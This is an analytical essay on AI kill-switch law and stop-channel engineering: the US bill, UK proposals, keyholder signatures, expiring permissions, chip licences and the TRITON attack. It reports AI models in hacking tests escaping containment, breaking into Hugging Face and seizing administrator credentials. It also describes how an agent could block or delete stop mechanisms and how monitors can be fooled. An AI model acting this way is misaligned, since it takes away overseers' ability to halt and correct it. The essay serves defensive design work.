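On average, more than half of the harmful agents kept going despite these messages, while the handwritten command stopped nearly all the legitimate ones. The messages also carry no proof of who wrote them, so a competitor or vandal who can post text on a page could use them to halt other people's agents. An in-band stop may still help a website owner who has nothing better, but a developer that runs its own model has much more reliable options.

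### What the US bill requires

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, days after news that an OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The bill would amend the law that governs CISA and have the agency write the detailed rules.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. CISA would have to update these definitions regularly. Each company would need the technical ability to:

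- stop inference, meaning the running of a trained model to produce answers;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. The bill doesn't mention revoking the credentials an agent holds on other companies' systems, so in the shop example, a developer could comply fully while the payment service went on processing refunds.

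The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to use these abilities after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last has no minimum level of harm, although any order must be proportionate to the incident.

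A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. It may also go to a federal appeals court. Violating the emergency provisions, for instance by ignoring an order, could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, 25 days of disobedience would cost a company that only just meets the revenue threshold as much as the system earned in a year. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the shutdown ability, could cost up to $2 million a day.

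The bill doesn't require anyone to protect the shutdown mechanism. It doesn't limit who inside a company may trigger a halt, require a second person's approval, or explain how a company should confirm that an order came from the government. Its closest provision instructs CISA to publish, within 180 days of enactment, voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. CISA could cover security in those standards, but companies would be free to ignore them.

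The bill also treats a blocked stop differently from a false one. A blocked stop counts as a covered incident, because someone or something has interfered with a lawful instruction, and the company must report it within 15 days. A false stop doesn't clearly fit any of the definitions. If an intruder took over a developer's console and switched off a model that thousands of hospitals were using, the company might have no duty to report it.

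Hall found the bill still in committee in mid-September, and Feldgoise and colleagues listed it among recent proposals on 12 November. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a September executive order by California's governor intended to help create an AI kill switch.

### The UK amendment

British MPs tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to A-Team Insight, it would allow regulations giving a minister the power to order a data centre to shut down, or to shut down AI systems it uses or deploys. The minister could use this power only as a last resort in an AI security or operational emergency. The regulations would come later, and A-Team Insight mentions no provision in the amendment for protecting the shutdown mechanism.

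The US bill applies to companies that offer AI systems, whereas this amendment would work through data centres. A minister could use it against an AI system whose developer is abroad or refuses to cooperate. But a data-centre operator may not know which of its customers' servers are running the dangerous system, and shutting down the whole building would also cut off unrelated businesses.

Members of the House of Lords also called for emergency shutdown powers, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted in Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, explains that blocking a dangerous model in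 Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere or developers abroad built another.

That is a good argument against expecting a national switch to shut a model down worldwide, but a weaker one against the narrower use the amendment describes. If a system running in a data centre near London is attacking a hospital, shutting it down there may end the attack even though the same model still runs in Virginia.

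The government chose a different approach. In a ministerial statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises it as a very broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither source describes it as a power to order a shutdown.

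The bill was still going through Parliament in late November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). On 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' changes and rejected one of them by 260 votes to 98, with Labour MPs casting nearly all of the 260 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The government probably has enough support in the Commons to keep out a shutdown power that it opposes.

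### The backdoor argument

The most detailed version of the critics' case is an opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*. It calls a kill switch a backdoor, or "deliberately engineered vulnerability". The argument has four steps:

1. The law would make developers build a way to force their AI systems offline.
2. Attackers will try to use it, and defenders will fail to stop them more often than not.
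3. Banks, power grids and water systems are coming to depend on AI agents.
4. Therefore, the law would give attackers a way to disrupt essential services.

Attackers seek out functions that can disable many machines at once. Those who wiped Stryker's devices and those who cut off Viasat's modems all used legitimate management commands. But there is no evidence that defenders usually lose, because nobody has counted the management planes that intruders tried and failed to take over.

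CyberScoop relies instead on the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed in 1993. Each chip attached a "Law Enforcement Access Field" to a call, which let the government recover the key and listen. In 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a flaw that let users block this access. The receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum, a short number with only 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random fields until one passed, then hold an encrypted conversation that the government could not decode. CyberScoop says that researchers found a flaw that year that let unauthorised people exploit the backdoor, but Blaze's flaw did not let strangers listen in. For a stop channel, the closest equivalent is a stop that is blocked rather than hijacked.

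CyberScoop also acknowledges that the Clipper Chip put the confidentiality of messages at risk, while a kill switch affects whether a system is available. The government itself held the means to decode Clipper calls, but under the US bill it sends an order and the company carries it out, so breaking into CISA would not by itself let an intruder switch off a model. The intruder could still send the company a forged order, and the threat of a $20 million daily penalty might discourage staff from taking time to check it.

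The damage a hijacked switch could do depends on what backup customers have. A bank that uses AI to draft letters can manage without it for a day. A water company whose pumps depend on an agent may not, but it would face the same problem if the developer had an ordinary outage. Under the bill, CISA would consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but customers wouldn't be required to have a backup.

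Bambauer and Nguyen argue in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a kill switch would create new dangers without solving the original problem. They begin with a scenario in which a rogue AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. A stop that depended on those passwords would fail, but cutting the servers' power or network connection wouldn't require them, so the scenario mainly supports external stops. Bambauer and Nguyen would prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience, but a developer could adopt these alongside a stop channel.

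A different objection concerns the people giving the orders. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would stop and what would justify it. The US bill names the official who decides and the actions that official may order, but it is much vaguer about what would justify an order. An official could read "loss of control" to include a minor malfunction that harmed nobody, and the company would have to comply before anyone reviewed the decision.

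Supporters have given reasons to have a working stop channel but have said little about how to keep intruders from hijacking it. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu argues that AI systems may resist human intervention and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Moran wants to ensure that people can still control what they build. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their own models.

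### Do developers already have this power?

The backdoor argument is much weaker if developers can already switch off their models, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to Roll Call, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every user. It restored access after the department lifted the controls.

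Anthropic could therefore cut off all users of a leading model without any kill-switch law. Any developer that runs a model on servers it controls can probably do the same, because its staff need to be able to replace faulty versions, close abusive accounts and take machines out of service. An intruder with the right account could use the same functions to cause an outage, so the bill would not create a new target for these models.

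The episode also weakens another CyberScoop objection, that foreign governments won't want American AI that Washington can turn off, because Washington had already caused a worldwide suspension under its existing powers. A more precise stop could have spared American users, and the bill takes a step toward one by requiring that companies be able to suspend particular users or accounts.

Some developers may still have to build a new remote control. Suppose a bank runs a licensed copy of a model in its own data centre, and the developer has no connection to it. If CISA interpreted "shut down" to include that copy, the developer would have to add a control that reached into the bank's network, which would be a backdoor in the critics' sense. The bill covers companies that provide AI through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". This suggests that it focuses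 on services the developer runs, but it doesn't clearly exclude other copies of the same system.

A legal duty could also make a developer's existing power to stop its models more dangerous. Today, a developer might need separate commands, and perhaps separate accounts, to stop a model in each region. To make sure it could obey an order quickly, it might combine them into one command that works everywhere. Anyone who took over the account that sends this command could then halt the model in seconds, just as legitimate staff could.

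Repealing or rejecting the law would leave the developer's existing console as exposed as before. Vermeer adds that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, since a shutdown hurts their operations and competitive position, and a legal order could overcome that reluctance. Congress could answer much of the backdoor argument by limiting the duty to systems that the developer can already control and requiring the mechanism to meet security standards.

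## False stops and blocked stops

A false stop is a halt triggered by mistake or by someone not entitled to trigger it. A blocked stop is a legitimate halt that fails to take effect. Protecting against one often makes the other more likely. If a halt needs three people's approval, an intruder has to take over three accounts, but staff also have to get three approvals while the system is doing damage. Similarly, a cap on how many servers one command can halt slows legitimate commands as well as malicious ones.

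Nuclear planners call their version of this problem the always/never dilemma. They want a lawful launch order to work every time and an unauthorised one never to work. War on the Rocks explains that a state that prefers "always" may accept a greater risk of unauthorised use, and that a common safeguard is to require two or more people to agree. Stopping an AI is usually reversible, unlike launching a missile.

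### Five keyholders

Suppose a developer gives signing keys to five people, and its servers halt a model once they receive enough valid signatures. Each keyholder has a 90% chance of responding in time in an emergency, and a 2% chance per year of losing control of their key to an intruder. Assume for now that these events are independent.

If the rule requires three signatures, the stop works when at least three keyholders respond. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so the chance that exactly three respond is:

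10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.0729.

The chances of exactly three responses (0.0729), exactly four (0.32805) and all five (0.59049) add up to 0.99144, so the stop is available 99.1% of the time. The same calculation with 2% in place of 90% gives the yearly chance that an intruder gets at least three keys, about 0.008%.

| Signatures required | Stop available | Yearly risk of a false stop | Keyholders an intruder must disable to block a stop |
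|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 9.6% | 5 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.38% | 4 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.008% | 3 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.00008% | 2 |
| 5 | 59% | Almost nil | 1 |

Requiring a second signature makes a false stop 25 times less likely, and the stop still fails in only about one emergency in 2,200. Requiring a third makes a false stop about 50 times less likely than with two, but the stop then fails in about one emergency in 117. Requiring all five is a poor choice, because the stop fails in 41% of emergencies and an intruder can block it by disabling one person's key.

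Whether to require two signatures or three depends on how often emergencies happen and how much harm a false stop or a blocked stop would do. Going from two to three lowers the yearly risk of a false stop by 0.38 percentage points and raises the chance of a blocked stop in each emergency by 0.81 points. If the developer expects one emergency a year, the third signature is worthwhile only if a false stop would do more than about twice as much harm as a blocked one. If it expects one every ten years, the third signature is worthwhile if a false stop would do more than about a fifth as much harm.

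The 90% figure also depends on the deadline. A keyholder who nearly always answers within a day may be asleep when the developer needs an answer in ten minutes. If all five live in the same time zone, they may all be asleep at once, so their absences aren't independent. The same problem arises if they all rely on one phone network, as most of Rogers's staff did.

### A shared identity provider

Now suppose that the five keyholders sign in through the same identity provider, and that an intruder has a 1% chance per year of taking it over. An intruder who controls the provider can sign as all of them. With three signatures required, the yearly risk of a false stop becomes:

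0.01 + (0.99 × 0.00008) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%.

That is about 130 times the risk with independent keyholders. Requiring all five signatures would leave the risk of a false stop at 1%, and the stop would fail in 41% of emergencies. Requiring two signatures from independent keyholders gives a lower risk of a false stop, 0.38%, than requiring five from keyholders who all depend on one provider.

The shared provider also makes a blocked stop more likely. If the provider goes down, or an intruder locks the five accounts, nobody can sign. The developer could avoid this by giving each person a key on a separate device and having the servers verify the signatures without contacting the provider. The keyholders would still share other things, such as an employer, a brand of security key and the software that counts their signatures. A fault in that software could let an intruder bypass the signature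 requirement, just as the fault in Cisco's SD-WAN let intruders in without an account.

### A command to stop and a permission to run

In the example so far, the model keeps running until a stop command arrives. The alternative is a permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. This works like the handle in some train cabs that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

An intruder can block a stop command by cutting the link that carries it. An AI agent with enough control over its own server might block it by discarding the message. Neither tactic keeps the system running for long if it needs a renewable permission, because the system halts when that permission runs out. To continue, the agent would have to forge a renewal or disable the check. However, anyone who can cut the link can cause a false stop without stealing a key.

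| Event | Command to stop | Permission to run |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails | Blocked stop | False stop once the permission expires |
| An intruder steals enough keys | False stop | Blocked stop, because the intruder can renew the permission |
| Too few keyholders respond | Blocked stop | False stop once the permission expires |

Requiring more signatures therefore has the opposite effect. If any one of the five keyholders can renew the permission, all five have to refuse before the system stops. If renewal takes three signatures, three refusals are enough, but the system may also halt because people are on holiday. With the same 90% chance of a response, each renewal has a 0.86% chance of failing. If the keyholders renew every week, the chance of at least one failure in a year is:

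1 − 0.99144⁵² ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

Starting early solves most of this. If the keyholders can try on three separate days before the permission expires, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all three fail is less than one in a million.

### Chip licences

Most detailed proposals for renewable permission concern the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) explains that no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and not connected to the internet. A chip that needs a fresh licence to keep running will stop without a signal when its current licence runs out.

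An earlier design works through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. In this design, which Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out, a licence is a small signed file. It names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The process has four steps:

1. The chip checks the regulator's signature, its own identity and whether it has used the licence before.
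2. It records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence again.
3. It adds the permitted cycles to its allowance and counts down as it works.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. Petrie estimated that existing chips with fairly common security features could support the design within a year, but warned that someone with the right equipment could attack the hardware.

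The 2025 design makes such attacks harder by putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right, and has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so an old licence cannot be reused. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of a leading AI chip.

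NVIDIA, which designs such chips, opposes the idea, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches "create single points of failure". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling unrestricted chips, but the objection has merit. Thousands of blocks in a chip protect against tampering with that chip, yet they may all trust the same licensing key. A thief with the key could license every chip, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy would permanently disable them all. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places, requiring signatures from several independent parties, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With those measures, the worst single failure would affect one batch.

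Chip licences are still mainly a proposal. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested an operating licence for AI chips. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Much of the interest in licences comes from export control and international agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents them as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt large training runs. A licence that lasts for days is better suited to that purpose than to stopping an agent that is attacking a hospital.

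### Grace periods

A permission that expires quickly gives a fast stop but makes the system fragile. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. If they can't, they could exchange licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices.

The necessary margin depends on how long outages last. Suppose a permission lasts 24 hours and the operator renews it every 12 hours. If the link fails just before a renewal, only 12 hours remain. In general:

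longest outage the system is sure to survive = length of permission − time between renewals.

This arrangement would have survived an outage as long as Facebook's in 2021, which lasted about six hours. Rogers's customers waited about 26 hours for service to return, and surviving an outage that long would take a 38-hour permission. But that permission would also let a dangerous system run for up to 38 hours after everyone has agreed to stop renewing it.

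Under the firmware design, an owner who expected a halt could also lengthen the delay by saving up several licences and using them one after another. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving proof that the chip has used its old ones.

Gradually reducing a chip's computing power when its licence expires is less disruptive than stopping it suddenly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or continue at reduced capacity at that point. With reduced capacity, a hospital could keep its most important AI services running during a long outage. But slowing a system only limits harm that depends on computing power, since a slow system can still send a stolen password to an attacker.

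For a model on a developer's own servers, a stop command and an expiring permission work well together. The command can halt most servers within seconds, and the expiry stops any that never received it. The developer can then allow a grace period of a day or two, because it doesn't rely on expiry to stop the model quickly. A long outage or a lost signing key could still cause a false stop.

### Partial and reversible stops

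A halt that does little harm and is easy to undo can safely require fewer signatures. Suppose any one of the five keyholders can pause a model for six hours, and three must sign to keep it off after that. If each keyholder has a 90% chance of responding, the pause is available 99.999% of the time. The developer can use the six hours to find the other keyholders. If that raises each person's chance of responding to 99%, the longer halt is also available 99.999% of the time, while the risk that an intruder triggers the longer halt stays at 0.008% a year.

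The cost is that one stolen key can pause the model. At a risk of 9.6% a year, the average loss is:

0.096 × 6 hours ≈ 0.58 hours, or about 35 minutes a year.

The developer also has to stop an intruder from repeating the pause every six hours, which would amount to a full halt. It could let each key pause the model once, then block further pauses from that key until other keyholders have reviewed the first.

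OpenAI has adopted a procedure with some of these features. According to Axios, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they are still unsure by then, they must pause it, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would let the agent continue. OpenAI introduced the procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic.

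An automatic stop depends on its detector. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. A system that relied on this monitor alone would often fail to stop. Lowering the alarm threshold might catch more attacks but would cause more false stops, which are easier to tolerate if each one is a short pause.

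Stops can also be limited in scope. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a control that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. A developer could let one person halt a request or session but require two or three signatures to halt an account. One signature could also be enough for the gentler measures in the US bill. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that operators can also unplug particular AI chips and leave the rest of a data centre running. It recommends keeping AI chips away from other important computing in case someone has to cut power to the whole building.

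Some pauses are harder to undo than they look. An agent may be paused after withdrawing money from one account but before paying it into another, or partway through updating a hospital's records. Restarting the model doesn't repair either problem. Before letting one person trigger a pause, the developer needs to test what happens to unfinished work.

### TRITON: an attack on a refinery's safety system

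Industrial plants have long used automatic stops. In 2017, intruders attacked the one at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia, which used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers to detect dangerous conditions and shut down equipment. These controllers act without a person's approval, according to E&E News.

*TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how safety controllers are designed to stop equipment rather than let it continue. Many can put equipment into a safe state if their main processors fail, and some do so even when they lose power. This resembles a permission to run, because the plant needs a working controller to operate. Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same logic and vote on every output, and it takes a processor out of service if it disagrees with the other two. Voting protects against a random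 fault in one processor, but malware that changed all three in the same way would win every vote, as would an intruder who controlled the identity provider of all five keyholders.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the intruders' route from public reports. They entered the office network by May 2017 through a misconfigured firewall, stole administrators' passwords and got through the refinery's VPN. From a server that stored plant data, they reached an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. There they installed a backdoor and later the TRITON malware, also called TRISIS, disguised as a genuine Triconex program.

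A physical key on each controller should have stopped the intruders at this point. When the key is in the "run" position, the controller refuses changes to its program, and nobody can turn the key over a network. But some of the refinery's controllers were in the "program" position during normal work. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the intruders discovered this and installed the malware on one of these controllers. Operators saw alarms about the key position but dismissed them because their procedures required acknowledging such alarms only once a day. FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends regular checks of the keys in addition to such alarms, which were not enough at Petro Rabigh.

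CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) found that the malware, once installed, accepted commands in any key position, so turning the key back after the infection would not have helped. The malware was only in the controller's working memory, so a full reset would have removed it, but someone first had to know it was there.

The first version of the malware caused a fault on 2 June 2017, and a controller shut down the refinery within minutes. Schneider Electric's engineers blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week. The intruders tried again with a new version, and at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August six controllers began a safe shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory says that code on their redundant processors had failed a validation check. Investigators found the malware after this second shutdown.

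The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the intruders designed TRITON to keep the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. They apparently intended a blocked stop but caused two false ones, partly because the controllers were designed to halt when they detected an inconsistency. The intruders' mistakes were just as important. The FBI blames bugs in the malware for the August shutdown. CISA found that the malware had already disabled one internal check that would have exposed it, so a better-written version might have stayed hidden until the refinery needed its safety system.

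Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the August shutdown lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue. That figure seems low for a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, even if only part of the complex stopped. But even a loss of $25 million a day is easier to accept than an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

Dragos considers an attack that shuts down a plant much easier than one that damages it. Almost any visible change to the safety system can make operators stop work, while causing damage requires detailed knowledge of the plant. A system that halts when in doubt therefore makes false stops the easier attack. Halting when in doubt is sensible for a refinery, which has a known safe state. An AI service that schedules ambulances may have no such state unless its customers keep a manual system ready, so halting it by default could be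 dangerous.

The June shutdown also shows a danger of stops that are easy to reverse. The refinery restarted without finding the cause, which gave the intruders two more months inside its network. A developer that lets one person pause a model should require at least two people to restart it after an unexplained halt. One of them should first check whether someone has tampered with the stop channel.

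## Applying the five protections to an AI stop channel

Engineers developed the five protections mainly to keep people out of consoles. A stop channel also has to keep out the AI systems it controls, and it has to work within minutes, possibly while much of the company's network is down.

### A model in three regions

Suppose a developer serves a model from rented cloud data centres in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore. If one region fails, its traffic moves to the other two. Four hundred business customers use agents that run on the developer's servers and hold credentials for the customers' email, payment and record systems. Together, these agents make about 400 payments a minute. The developer's engineers also use agents built on the same model to write and deploy code.

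Each region has a stop server, a small machine that only checks halt commands and carries them out. Five keyholders can sign a command, and any server the command misses stops when its permission to run expires (see "False stops and blocked stops"). A valid command shuts down the model's servers and freezes the queue of tasks that agents have already requested. It also cuts off the credential broker, a service that stores customers' credentials and uses them on the agents' behalf. An agent that works through a broker never sees the password, so the agent can't copy it or pass it on.

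### How strong an attack to expect

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help or a planted way in. The network's defences included separate directories for office, management and research systems, and a dedicated workstation for privileged administration (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

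The models had their safeguards switched off, and no defenders were watching. The target was the research directory, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have taken over the management directory. Unlike most real companies, the network had no cloud identity provider. The models had an easier start than AISI intended, because a badly configured router let them reach protected internal services directly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "design reviewed", and Britain's NCSC had helped with the review, but a sound design didn't prevent this gap in the running network. At $168 a run, an attacker could afford to keep looking for such gaps.

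An incident at OpenAI bears more directly on stop channels. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models in a hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its later technical report, OpenAI said that agents had also obtained administrator credentials inside its own research systems. They gained tokens for its cloud identity service and the service that stores its secrets. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI found no effect on its products or customer data, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. But a stop channel that relied on those identity and secrets services would have been within the agents' reach.

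Halting the models also took longer than the word "stop" suggests:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the active tests |
| 23 July | Staff report that all workloads using this family of models are shut down |
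| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and running of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff find another saved version from the same family and shut it down |

In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. Its staff wrongly believed that the models had no internet access, and the test instructions said the same. Anthropic had earlier blamed a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to evade oversight, so these cases are evidence of poor isolation, not of resistance to being stopped.

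Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems in tests that summer. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. If a developer protected its stop channel only against ingenious attacks, the channel would still be vulnerable to these basic methods.

### Separation from models and agents

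No model or agent should be able to connect to a stop server or use an account that administers one. In the three-region deployment, the stop server opens every connection to the model's servers and accepts nothing from them. It accepts commands only if keyholders have signed them. It runs in its own cloud account, which has permission to shut down the machines in the model's account. OpenAI is introducing a related control in its research systems to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

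Whoever holds the top-level administrator account for the developer's cloud service can still withdraw the stop server's permission. Like a hypervisor console, this account is a management plane above the stop channel. The developer can't remove the account, but it can restrict it to two or three people and give no AI agent access.

An engineer's own AI agent, if it can deploy code to the stop servers, can disable them without breaking in and without trying to avoid a halt. For example, if asked to cut cloud costs, it may delete three stop servers because they have been idle for months. An AI system that the channel can halt should therefore not administer the channel, and a person should review any change it writes to the channel's code.

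A reviewer who only asks the same model whether its code is safe has not checked the code independently. Keeping the stop program short makes human review realistic. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader can review a 2,000-line program in ten hours. A model from another developer could give a second opinion, since this channel can't halt that model, but a person should still make the decision.

AI systems can safely help test the separation. OpenAI is working towards having its models continuously attack its research environment to check that controls still hold. For the stop channel, the developer could give a test agent the broadest rights any working agent has and tell it to try to reach the stop servers from each region. Every attempt should fail and raise an alert. The developer should repeat the test after each network change, because a single new route can undo the separation.

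The main drawback is slower work. Two or three engineers have to maintain the stop servers by hand, while agents do the same jobs everywhere else. Urgent fixes to the stop program also have to wait for a reviewer.

### A path that works during an outage

Keyholders should be able to halt all three regions when the company's network and sign-in service are both down. Each keyholder's device needs a mobile connection that doesn't pass through the company's network, and the keyholders should not all use the same operator. The device stores the stop servers' IP addresses, with a printed copy in a safe, so that nobody needs DNS to find them. Facebook and Rogers both lost their management access along with their main networks, and a developer that announces a halt over its own chat system could lose that system in the same way.

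A developer that rents its data centres can't install its own cable to every server. Its stop servers rely on the cloud company's management service to shut machines down, so a fault in that service could prevent the shutdown. The expiring permission would still stop the machines, though more slowly. The developer could also arrange to have the cloud company cut off the servers after a phone call. An impostor might make that call, so the cloud company should ring back two keyholders on numbers agreed in advance.

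A second mechanism is more valuable with three regions than with one. If the halt works 99% of the time in each region, and failures are independent, the chance that it works in all three is:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

In the other 3% of cases at least one region keeps running, and the recovery software may send it the traffic from the regions that stopped. If each region has a second, independent mechanism that also works 99% of the time, both mechanisms in a region fail together 0.01% of the time. The chance of halting all three regions then rises to 99.97%.

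To test the path, engineers can block the stop channel from using the company's network, sign-in service and DNS, then ask keyholders to halt one region from home. The extra connections cost little compared with the servers they control. Their main drawback is that each one gives an intruder another way to approach the stop servers, so someone has to patch and monitor it.

### Workstations without AI assistants

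Keyholders should sign halt commands on a dedicated device with no email, general web browsing or AI assistant. Office software increasingly includes assistants that can read the screen and act for the user. Under the clean source principle, the stop channel's security depends on any assistant that can operate the keyholder's device. If that assistant runs on the model the keyholder is trying to halt, the model becomes part of its own stop channel, and the assistant may stop working partway through the halt.

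The device should show exactly what the keyholder is about to sign, such as "Halt Ireland". Its updates should come from a system that the developer's agents can't change.

Keyholders also need reliable information. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed its most serious incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and this persuaded the monitor that nobody was being harmed. A keyholder who reads only an AI-written summary of an emergency could make the same mistake. Keyholders should therefore be able to see the raw records of payments and network connections on a separate screen, and at least one person on duty should know how to read them.

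Five keyholders who each have one device at home and one for travel need ten devices, and two spares bring the total to twelve. That is a small expense for a developer of this size, but carrying a second device on holiday is a nuisance, and people will be tempted not to do it. A fair test is to page keyholders at 3 a.m. without warning and measure how long each takes to sign a practice command. The developer should also inspect the devices regularly for unapproved software.

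### Immediate halts and delayed changes

Ordinary just-in-time rights would be dangerous here. If a keyholder had to wait 30 minutes for approval to halt the agents, the agents would make another 12,000 payments in that time. The halt keys should therefore work at any hour with no activation step.

This means accepting standing rights. Five keys that always work add up to 43,800 key-hours a year, about ten times the 4,160 account-hours of the 20 administrators in the earlier example. The developer can limit the danger by restricting each key to signing a halt, so that it can't restart the model, read customers' data or change the stop program.

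Just-in-time rights and second-person approval should apply to everything else. Adding a keyholder, updating the stop program or exempting a server from halts should require a second person's approval and a one-day wait, with a notice to all five keyholders. An intruder who tried to add a key would then have to go unnoticed for a day. Removing a stolen key can't wait that long, but an intruder could use quick removals to block a halt, so the system should allow only one immediate removal a day.

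Staff can test the rights by trying to restart the system with a halt key and trying to add a new keyholder without the required delay. Both attempts should fail. The delay becomes a problem when a repair to the stop program can't wait a day. The developer could keep the old version running on one stop server until the new version has passed its tests.

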